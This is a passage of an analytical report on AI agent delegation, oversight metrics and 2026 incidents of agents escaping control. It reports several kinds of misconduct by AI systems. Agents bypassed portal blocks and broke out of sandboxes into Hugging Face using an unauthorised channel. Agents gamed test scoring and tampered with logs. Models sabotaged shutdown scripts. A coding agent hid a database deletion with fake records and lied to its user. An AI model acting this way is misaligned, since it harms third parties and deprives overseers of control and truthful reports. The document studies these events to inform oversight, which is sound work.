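As with social media feeds, some control moves from users to the company that runs the system. Anthropic trains both the agent and the classifier and sets the defaults for what counts as risky. Organisations can add their own prohibitions, but few will examine every default.

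The classifier looks for dangerous commands and doesn't judge whether the code is right. The agent could stop the café app from charging twice by making every coffee free, without running a command that looks dangerous. Somebody would have to notice the mistake in the pull request.

### Who reads the finished code?

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company set its programmers the goal of using AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests per engineer, within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

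The average number of pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers compared each developer's change with that of colleagues in the same months and estimated that AI had multiplied output by about 1.46, so it accounted for only part of the increase. The pull requests also became larger, which suggests that developers weren't splitting their work into smaller pieces to reach their target.

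By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written. The total had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times. The company made up the difference mainly with automated reviewers:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
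| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

These percentages understate the change because the number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were later 310. The number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99, roughly a ninefold increase, while the number with written human comments rose from 39 to about 65. People at this company were reviewing more code carefully than before, but agents were producing code faster than people could read it.

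Quality did not visibly decline. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and his colleagues regard this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not against slower damage. A team reverts a change only if someone notices the fault, and code that works today may be hard to maintain in three years. The company was also an unusually favourable case because it set no limit on spending on AI tools and had many new projects, where AI helped most.

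Reviewers checked AI-written code rather than simply approving it. AI-written pull requests were about as likely to get a human review as other pull requests by the same author in the same month, and they took around 20% longer to merge after the first human review began. All code, whether or not AI wrote it, got less review because there was more of it.

This may be reasonable for a company that can revert a bad change within minutes, but it is riskier for one whose software can do damage before anyone reacts, as Knight Capital's did in 45 minutes.

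Open-source projects show a similar pattern, with large differences between users. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 public code repositories from AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI, a rate that had hardly changed since early 2024. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this difference disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. The gap came largely from people who run large numbers of agents. Fewer than 30% of their pull requests had a human review, compared with about 50% for the same group in early 2024, before such tools were in use.

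Part of the difference may be that these people were less inclined to seek review from the start. But the further fall suggests that running many agents makes it harder to have other people check the work.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular open-source projects. Agents wrote 72% of the review comments on these pull requests. Maintainers can read a change without leaving a comment, so the share that nobody looked at is probably lower than 61%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that about two thirds of the pull requests people wrote with AI came from contributors who didn't own the code they were changing. Projects approved these faster and with less scrutiny than AI-assisted pull requests from core members. When people worked without AI, contributors who didn't own the code waited longer for approval than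 core members did.

### What AI companies report about their own code

The highest published shares of AI-written code come from companies that sell AI. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code and that engineers reviewed and accepted it. Much of that came from tools that complete a line as a programmer types, which delegates much less than giving an agent the whole task.

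Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. By September the figure was over 90% of contributions, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, which cites the company's filing for its stock market listing. Each engineer was also contributing more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the filing doesn't define a contribution or specify how much of the code went into use without human changes. The figures come from internal records that nobody outside the company has verified, and Anthropic sells Claude, so they also serve as advertising.

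A share of code also doesn't show who decided what to build. Anthropic tried to measure something closer to this with its R&D Automation Index, which rates how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Its scale, from the research organisation Epoch AI, runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

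Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks in its July 2026 work records and messages, which it sorted into 378 types at the most detailed level, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each type, and separate copies of Claude assigned the ratings. By this measure, Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the measured work was at AL3 or above, but none had reached AL5.

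This kind of delegation would bear on Good's forecast of an intelligence explosion, but at AL4 people still choose the task and supervise it. How much the rise to 26% counts as evidence therefore depends on what the supervision involves. It also depends on how reliably Claude rates its own role, since it could make the same mistake in every rating.

Automated systems do most of the routine monitoring. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. A monitor checked every action before it ran and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 of that month's billion-plus decisions. A second system examined the agents' work afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that these went to further automated review, and that only the 50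 or so most urgent reached a person. People therefore see a very small share of the flagged transcripts, about one in 2,000, and rely on software to pick the right ones.

Employees also supervise the agents they work with. *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, Business Today's account of a study Anthropic published in October, reports that agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. This suggests that the work still depends heavily on people. Yet in some teams, reading everything Claude produced in these sessions could have taken more than half the working week, according to the Russian-language report *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026). Staff said that checking results and coordinating work had become serious limits on using more agents.

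METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has done the one partial outside check. It worked with Anthropic from August to October and interviewed Anthropic's staff. It found that researchers used the models mainly as assistants, not replacements, and that progress didn't yet depend on fully autonomous contributions, although there were signs that these might soon matter more. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that Anthropic could censor confidential information and removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than usual.

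Anthropic could still stop its agents and have its engineers write code by hand, but they would produce far less, perhaps a fortieth as much if they worked as they did in 2024. Junior staff also fell from 27% to 9% of the company's technical hires between January 2025 and June 2026, so a smaller share of its engineers will have learned the work there as juniors. AI may not be the only cause, because Anthropic was growing and reorganising at the same time.

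## When AI agents exceeded their authority in 2026, did people regain control?

In 2026 several AI companies discovered that their agents had entered other organisations' computers without permission. Most of these agents were being tested or trained, without some of the safeguards that released products have. The cases show how long people took to notice, what they could still stop, and what they could not undo.

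### The Medicare portal

In June, OpenAI asked an internal agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent went to the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, where researchers look up aggregated figures. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent got around the restrictions and read files that weren't public. These included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, and Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor".

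Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. The breach happened early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI had recorded it internally by 12 August, during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" it began after the Hugging Face intrusion in July. On 10 September it emailed the public tip-off address of the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff first saw the email a day and a half later, and about another week passed before the prime minister's office heard.

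Australia received its first notice 83 days after the breach. (TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives 84 days because it counts from 18 June, the date in the United States.) Apparently nobody knew about the breach for the first 54 days. OpenAI then knew for 29 days before the Australian government did, so better monitoring alone would not have prevented the whole delay. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the late notice, but also wanted investigators to find out why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

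Nobody seems to have stopped the agent. It had probably finished its task weeks before anyone looked, and OpenAI found no sign that it had kept any access. The Australian government could repair the portal and ask for the data to be moved to a better-protected site, but it couldn't undo the agent's reading of the files. The government had also delegated nothing to this agent. Unlike the café manager, who could press a stop button, it didn't know the agent was operating.

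### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The July intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was more serious. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full abilities. The agents ran in isolated environments, and OpenAI had delegated to them attacks on practice targets inside the test. They instead got onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks, and broke into its live systems between 11 and 13 July. They downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's August technical report.

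*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* describes what Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In a summary published the next day, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had communicated through a channel that nobody had authorised. Within four hours, the agents had found a way of cheating that worked throughout the test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring software to accept it, and also tried to tamper with logs.

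Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several chances to stop this earlier. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent using an early version of the message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to a security test, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after agents overloaded an internal service, staff found that agents had also gained administrator control of it. They took the service offline and blocked the routes they knew about. Security tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way onto the internet.

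Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The company reported the intrusion to law enforcement and made it public on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether its own data was affected. After another alarm on 19 July, OpenAI's staff found credentials that matched the stolen ones, and on 20 July they realised that the intruders were probably their own agents.

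They stopped the tests immediately, but the clean-up took longer. Agents running a different model had found keys left behind by earlier agents and used them to regain administrator control. OpenAI began rebuilding the systems the agents had reached. It stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July, and on 29 July it shut down another version from the same family that it had found in the meantime.

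About 55 days passed between the first sighting in late May and the first containment measures on 20 July. A letter to OpenAI from US state attorneys general (2026) quotes an account of tests that ran so fast, and produced so much data, that employees sometimes struggled to keep up. Speed can't be the whole explanation, because the warning signs had been there for weeks. According to OpenAI's report, the leaders responsible for handling incidents hadn't grasped the significance of the message board. Shutting down the tests worked whenever someone decided to do it, although in early July staff restarted them too soon.

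Hugging Face could replace its credentials, and both companies could rebuild their servers, but neither could undo the copying of private data. One agent had put a few rows from a private dataset into a public one, where anyone might have read them.

Most of what outsiders know about the clean-up comes from OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI set the terms of the outside review, which covered roughly the week of the breach and left out the separate intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure.

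### Anthropic's search of its own records

*OpenAI开始断网训练最强模型* (程, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its records and found three cases in which Claude had entered real third-party systems during security tests. Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) adds that the company misconfigured the tests, some of which dated back to April. As at OpenAI, the delegated task was to attack practice targets. One of the models published a harmful software package that ran on 15 systems. People can clean those systems, but nobody can reverse the fact that the package ran.

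The table gives the dates for the three cases, with Australian time for Medicare.

| | Medicare portal | Hugging Face | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| First unauthorised access | 19 June | 11 July (live systems) | April |
| Developer knew | By 12 August | 20 July | July |
| Developer told the organisation | 10 September | 20 July | Unknown |
| Public disclosure | 24 September | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 30 July |
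| From access to developer's knowledge | 54 days | 9 days | About 3 months or more |
| From knowledge to notice | 29 days | Same day | Unknown |
| From access to public disclosure | 97 days | 5 days | 91 to 120 days, depending on the day in April |

The delay was shortest in the Hugging Face case, where the victim itself noticed the intrusion. In the other two cases the developers found the breaches by searching old records, and they might not have searched if Hugging Face had noticed nothing.

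Outsiders were the first to notice in other cases too. In June the moderators of a little-used German wiki for programmers began deleting pages that OpenAI's agents had filled with messages, and one agent posted a workaround for the others. The activity ended abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, which suggests that staff had found out and shut the agents down. The company said nothing publicly until September, when researchers published a report on roughly 17,000 posts. It then promised rules for disclosing such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). In August OpenAI (2026) had announced that two outside testing partners had caught its models exceeding the limits of their tests. Meta and British government researchers made similar disclosures that summer, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's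 *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026).

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. If each organisation had one incident, the rate across billions of runs would be less than about one in ten million. But some organisations may have had several incidents, and the figure includes only what the review has found.

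### What the companies stopped, and what has restarted

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI stopped much more than the agents involved. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, it first paused the use of its most advanced models in research wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It did so partly because of early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at attacking computer systems. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

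OpenAI also now expects staff to pause an activity if monitoring software flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Under that rule, staff would probably have stopped the test after the alarm on 27 June. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, and firms facing competition are tempted to cut this kind of expense.

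OpenAI soon faced another incident when, on 20 September, a model in training got past a restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most advanced models and resumed both on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause lasted 11 days, so it apparently began on the day of the incident. Responding the same day was a great improvement on 55 days, although the September incident was also much simpler.

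OpenAI resumed training under tighter conditions, saying that "the responsible approach is to conduct frontier model training with no internet access", as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Its models now practise on a stored copy of part of the web. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company had its own agents try to break out of the new environment. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some outside connection, and OpenAI fixed those weaknesses. It said the agents had found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors.

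That is some reassurance, but it comes from the company being tested. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported that they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a separate pilot review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

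OpenAI also shelved the October release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The company was still citing the decision in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model is easiest to withdraw before release, because no customer has yet arranged any work around it.

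At the end of August, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had also halted external security tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It is unclear whether the external tests have restarted.

### Would they stop again?

The companies chose to pause and chose when to restart. In February, months before these incidents came to light, Anthropic had rewritten its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it plans to have as its models become more capable. The new version dropped a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Kulveit and colleagues had predicted that competition would push firms to give up control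 they would rather keep, and Anthropic wrote that reasoning into its policy.

In August, days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic argued that it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. By the end of the month, Anthropic had disclosed a narrower halt of its own. This was consistent with its argument because the halt covered particular tests and training environments, not the models as a whole. Anthropic evidently will stop some work without a pledge, but outsiders now have less basis for predicting when it would stop the rest.

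OpenAI's pauses are better evidence of willingness, since it says its new security measures caused "great cost and delays" to its research. But one pause lasted two weeks and the other 11 days, and they followed incidents that had embarrassed the company or were likely to. Nothing that happened in 2026 shows whether OpenAI would stop for a year while a rival caught up.

### Two ways to read the cases

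Someone who fears a machine takeover can reasonably count these cases as evidence. If AI agents were just ordinary automation, we would have little reason to expect them to look for a way past a refusal, share what they find with hundreds of other agents and try to alter the logs. These cases should therefore have a higher likelihood ratio than rising use does. One of the investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get".

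How much higher the ratio should be depends on the circumstances. In the Hugging Face case, the main model was a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI then asked it to break into things and removed the safeguards that might have stopped it, so a break-in is less surprising than it would be during ordinary office work. The Medicare agent did far less damage, but its case may be more informative because it is harder to explain this way. That agent was only supposed to look up some figures.

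In both cases the agents seem to have pursued their assigned tasks by means nobody had approved. OpenAI says its agents attacked Hugging Face to solve the test, and they set up lasting access to some systems in the process. Agents could do all of this without the will that Samuel said machines lack.

The opposite reading is that people regained control. Hugging Face expelled the agents within about two days, OpenAI shut down the models responsible, and no agent is known to have kept its access. Some of the harm was permanent, but the harm can also be permanent when a human steals files. Lasting loss of control would mean that OpenAI had tried to stop its agents and failed, or could no longer accept the consequences of stopping them. The cases look like deviations on Stix and colleagues' scale, although the one at Hugging Face was hard to contain for an event of its size.

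This reading is the better description of what happened, but the cases were an easy test in one respect. Only a small number of OpenAI's staff used the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, and no customer depended on it, so OpenAI could shut off access and lose only research time. The cases therefore show that people could stop these agents, though often late, but they show very little about whether people could do without agents that already run part of a business. If OpenAI had to withdraw an agent that thousands of firms used for purchasing, it would have to weigh the danger of leaving the agent on against the disruption to those firms' supplies.

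## Which measurements could tell reversible delegation from loss of control?

A firm can find out whether it could manage without an AI agent by switching the agent off for a day and counting how much work its staff get done. Most published figures about AI agents measure something easier, such as how long an agent works alone or how often people approve its actions. Even when accurate, these figures may not show whether people could take the work back.

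### How much people delegate

The simplest measure of delegation is how long an agent works without interruption, as in Anthropic's figures for the longest turns in Claude Code. These turns would get longer if users were sensibly trusting a better agent, but also if users no longer understood what it was doing. The café chain's agent placed every order alone both before and after the buyers left, so a measure of how much it did alone would not have changed when they left.

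METR's time horizon is the length of the tasks that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need for them. It doesn't measure unattended work, and Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of research on agents, warn against reading it as the time an agent can safely work alone. A system with an eight-hour horizon fails at half of the tasks that would take a skilled person eight hours. The horizon doesn't measure whether anyone would notice those failures or could repair them.

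Approval settings record what a user has agreed to check, which may differ from what she reads. In Anthropic's experiment, most testers approved a dangerous command when the software prompted them for approval.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, offers a more careful scale. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to act without its user, and it sorts agents by the role that the user plays:

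| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the tasks with the agent, and can take over its part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent plans and does the work |
| 4 | Approver | Accepts or refuses actions that the agent proposes |
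| 5 | Observer | Watches the agent work |

Developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its ability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a simple agent that runs calculations in the background all day has a lot. This makes the scale useful for designing products, but one level can cover both reversible delegation and loss of control. The café buyers who understood an alert and cancelled the cups were observers, and the manager who couldn't interpret the same alert two years later was one too. A new setting could make her an operator, but she still wouldn't know how to order the milk.

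The levels don't measure human involvement either, because in the essay, a user can be another AI agent. An agent at level 1 might take all its instructions from a second agent, with no person taking part.

Levels 2 and 3 differ in reversibility, since a collaborator can take over the agent's work directly, whereas a consultant may only be able to pause the agent and ask for changes. But Zhu and Cai caution against treating a takeover button as proof of effective control. Even if the software permits a takeover, somebody must still be able to do the work. The essay also proposes autonomy certificates, in which an outside body would describe how an agent behaves. A certificate might help a firm choose an agent, but it would contain no information about the firm's own staff.

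### Whether oversight works

Many firms could easily calculate an override rate, which is the share of an agent's proposals that people reject or change. If reviewers look at every proposal and never reject a good one, then:

override rate = share of proposals that are wrong × share of wrong proposals that reviewers catch

An override rate of 2% could mean that the agent is wrong 2% of the time and reviewers catch every error. It could also mean that the agent is wrong 20% of the time and reviewers catch only a tenth of the errors, so 18 of every 100 proposals go ahead although they are wrong. If reviewers sometimes reject good proposals, the agent might make no mistakes at all while reviewers needlessly change 2% of its work.

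A change in the override rate is just as hard to interpret, because overrides become rarer both when an agent improves and when its reviewers get tired. A high rate isn't necessarily a good sign, since the merchants at the car-parts retailer lowered profits by overruling their software.

Planted errors can help show whether a low override rate means the agent is rarely wrong or reviewers are missing its errors, because the firm knows how many it planted. If reviewers catch 45 of 50 planted errors, they probably catch about 90% of similar real ones. An override rate of 2% then suggests the agent is wrong about 2.2% of the time. If they catch only 5 of the 50, the same override rate suggests it is wrong 20% of the time.

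The second estimate is much less certain. With 5 catches in 50, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 4% to 21%, which puts the agent's error rate between about 9% and 46%. A firm with poor reviewers therefore knows little about how often its agent makes errors, and it would need to plant many more errors to find out.

Airport security has used this method for years. Software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag, then notifies the screener that the weapon was fake. Governments also send people through checkpoints with mock weapons. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover US investigators had got past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Counting the weapons that screeners found could not have revealed this, because nobody knew how many they had missed.

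The planted errors have to resemble real ones. A buyer who notices an order for ten times too many cups may still miss a supplier that charges 3% too much. Anthropic's testers saw obviously dangerous commands, so they would probably have caught even fewer subtle ones.

A firm should also record what the agent produced before anyone corrected it. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, a preprint by an independent researcher, gives a formula that shows why:

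delivered quality = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *c*

Here *s* is the share of the agent's work that is right before correction, and *c* is the share of its errors that reviewers catch and put right. Two very different systems can deliver the same quality:

| Agent right before correction | Errors caught | Delivered quality | Quality if reviewers stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Half | 80% + 10% = 90% | 80% |
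| 70% | Two thirds | 70% + 20% = 90% | 70% |

A customer would see no difference between the two rows. If the agent got worse while its reviewers worked harder, the firm could move from the first row to the second without any more complaints. Azevedo calls this masking, and measures it by dividing the delivered quality by the agent's own success rate. In his example, the agent is right two thirds of the time and its reviewers catch 70% of its errors. Delivered quality is again 90%, so the agent looks 35% better than it is. A manager who gave the agent more freedom because of the 90% figure would be mistakenly crediting it with its reviewers' corrections.

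The same reasoning gives the smallest share of the agent's work that people must review to reach a target:

share to review = (target − *s*) ÷ ((1 − *s*) × *c*)

If an agent is right 55% of the time and reviewers catch 65% of its errors, a firm with an accuracy target of 80% needs people to check about 85% of the agent's work. If tired reviewers caught only half of the errors, that share would rise to 111%, so the firm couldn't reach its target even if people checked everything.

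Evidence about an agent also goes out of date as its tasks change. In Azevedo's model, the firm's estimate of an agent's success rate settles at a weighted average of the true rate and the firm's starting guess. The true rate gets more weight when new observations arrive quickly and old ones lose relevance slowly. If an agent is consistently right 80% of the time and the starting guess is 50%, the estimate settles at 75% when observations arrive five times as fast as they expire. It settles at only 60% when they arrive half as fast as they expire. Firms that give an agent more freedom often examine less of its raw work, so their grounds for trusting it weaken as they rely on it more.

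The simplified formulas assume that reviewers never change a correct answer to a wrong one and that every error is equally easy to catch. Azevedo tested his wider theory mainly on simulated data, but the arithmetic of masking doesn't depend on those simulations.

Even a perfect measurement of oversight would not show whether people could take the work back from AI agents. Someone may be good at spotting a wrong invoice but unable to negotiate a contract. If software does the checking, a firm could catch nearly every error even if none of its staff could still do the work.

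### Whether people can take the work back

Recoverability has several parts, and a firm could measure each of them directly:

| Measurement | How a firm could take it | Published results for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | Plant a fault and time how long it takes someone to report it | Delays of nine days to three months or more in the 2026 intrusions |
| Time to stop | Order a shutdown without warning and time it | Laboratory tests of whether models permit a shutdown |
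| Actions nobody can undo | Take a sample of actions and try to reverse them | Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible |
| Performance without the agent | Switch it off for a day and compare the work done | Apparently none for firms that have delegated a whole job |
| Cost of return | Price the staff, training, records and lost business | Apparently none |

Laboratory tests of stopping mostly concern the model's behaviour. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) describes experiments in which Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tried to shut models down mid-task. OpenAI's 2025 model o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of the first 100 runs. Clearer instructions made sabotage rarer but didn't eliminate it in every model. The models could edit the script that was supposed to stop them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus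 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends placing the stop mechanism outside the agent's reach. How long it takes to stop the agent would then depend mainly on how quickly a person decides to use the mechanism.

A firm also shouldn't rely on the agent to report these measurements. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, the coding agent that wiped a production database in 2025 created over 4,000 fake user records, which hid the deletion. It also falsely told its user that the data couldn't be restored, which delayed the recovery.

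The companion report to the Singapore Consensus describes a proposal from Google Cloud for "undo stacks", which group an agent's actions so that people can reverse them together. The report leaves the question of how to retire an agent to future research, including how to export its data and cancel its access rights. A firm that wanted to return the work to people would need to know how to do this, and would also need enough staff to take over.

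Zhu and Cai, whose review covers research up to the end of August 2026, found much better evidence for the growing range of actions agents can take than for people's ability to verify those actions or recover from them. Researchers who tested recovery often did so in settings they could reset. They can restore a simulated shop after every trial, but a real shop may have lost its customers. Zhu and Cai suggest, as a rule of thumb rather than a score, that firms widen an agent's powers only as fast as the evidence improves that they can detect failures and recover safely.

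Pedersen and colleagues' colonoscopy trial in Norway comes closest to measuring how doctors return to working without AI, but its doctors had never delegated the examination itself. For work that people have delegated more fully, the best examples to follow come from other industries.

In one such drill from aviation, Casner and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still handle the controls and read the instruments fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that were usually automated, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. A drill that tested only their handling of the controls would have missed most of these problems. An office that drills its staff should likewise make them decide what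 to order, not just fill in the order form.

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and insurers to have tested plans for leaving any technology supplier that supports a critical function. British regulators require large financial firms to state how long a disruption to each important service they could tolerate, and to show that they can stay within that limit. These rules come close to measuring recoverability, but a firm could satisfy them by switching to another supplier's agent, even if it could not do the work itself.

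The EU's AI Act will give the people who oversee high-risk systems formal authority to stop a system, reverse its output or decide not to use it. Working without the system for a day would show how much real authority they have.

### One insurer over two years

An imaginary travel insurer receives 200 claims a day and employs 20 people who can each decide ten. It brings in an AI agent to decide claims, and staff review some of its decisions. The insurer plants errors among the reviewed claims, audits a sample of the agent's raw decisions, and switches the agent off for one day every three months.

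| | Month 1 | Month 12 | Month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims the agent decides without review | 20% | 70% | 95% |
| Agent right before correction | 90% | 95% | 96% |
| Override rate in reviewed claims | 8% | 4% | 1% |
| Planted errors caught | 80% | 80% | 25% |
| Correct decisions after review | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Time to notice a planted fault | 1 day | 1 day | 9 days |
| Time to stop the agent | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
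| Claims decided on a day without the agent | 200 | 180 | 30 |
| Time to return fully to human decisions | None | 3 weeks | 8 months |

In the first year the insurer delegates much more, but every employee still spends one day a week deciding claims from scratch. Two people leave and 18 remain. In the second year the insurer ends the weekly practice to save money, and 13 more people leave. When the agent is off, the remaining five are slow and decide six claims each.

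Delegation rises by 50 percentage points in the first year, when recoverability barely changes, and by 25 points in the second, when recoverability collapses. A regulator who tracked only the share of unreviewed claims would have been more alarmed by the first year, and one who tracked only the quality of decisions would not have been alarmed by either.

The override rate halves in the first year because the agent makes half as many errors. It falls again in the second year, although the agent hardly improves, because the reviewers miss most of the errors they used to catch. Only the planted errors and the audit of raw decisions distinguish these two causes.

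The times matter in combination. Suppose a fault makes the agent wrongly approve 20 claims a day, and the insurer waits three days before it pays. At month 12, staff review 60 claims a day, so they would see about six of the bad ones and catch about five on the first day, in time to cancel every bad payment. At month 24, they review ten claims a day, see one bad one and catch one every four days. The stop button works as fast as before, but staff don't recognise a pattern until the ninth day, when six days of bad payments, or 120 in all, have already gone out.

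Whether the insurer has lost control depends on whether it could replace the agent before the delays became unacceptable. Suppose it has promised customers a decision within four weeks. At month 12, the backlog would grow by 20 claims a day without the agent, and the insurer could hire and train two people in three weeks. At month 24, the backlog would grow by 170 claims a day, and fully returning to work without the agent would take eight months. The delegation was reversible at month 12 but not at month 24, even though the agent never resisted anyone.

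### Signs across a whole society

Testing firms one at a time doesn't show whether many of them could stop using AI agents at once. Ten insurers might each plan to replace their agents by hiring 15 experienced people, when only 40 such people are looking for work. Any one of the plans would succeed on its own, but most would fail if all ten insurers tried them in the same month. A regulator would have to test many firms together, or at least count how many rely on the same people and suppliers.

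Kulveit and colleagues call for indicators at this scale. For the economy, they suggest measuring AI's share of national income separately from those of labour and capital, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. For culture and politics, their suggestions include the proportion of widely shared content that AI produces, the complexity of legislation, and how well democratic processes still influence policy. Most of these measure how much people have delegated. The influence of democratic processes is the hardest to quantify, but it is closer to recoverability because it concerns whether people can still change an outcome they dislike.

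Indirect signs may appear before official statistics do. The Singapore Consensus cites an analysis of posts on a ChatGPT forum, where discussion of emotional dependence rose sharply almost six months before the mainstream press reported the problem. Firms that failed to take work back from agents might also leave traces, such as repeated job advertisements for skills that nobody has any more.

A different approach is to watch the AI systems. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, of the Institute for Security and Technology in the United States, borrow a method that intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to warn of attacks. An analyst first lists indicators, meaning things an adversary might do in preparation, and then looks for documented cases. Their seven indicators for AI are:

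- scheming, or secretly pursuing other goals while appearing to comply
- manipulation of users or operators
- deception
- self-preservation, such as avoiding shutdown
- unauthorised acquisition of resources
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that works in training but causes harm elsewhere
- drift in a model's behaviour over time

They combine the documented cases into a warning level:

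| Level | Main signs |
|---|---|
| 0 | No cases in research, testing or real use |
| 1 | Cases only in research or controlled tests |
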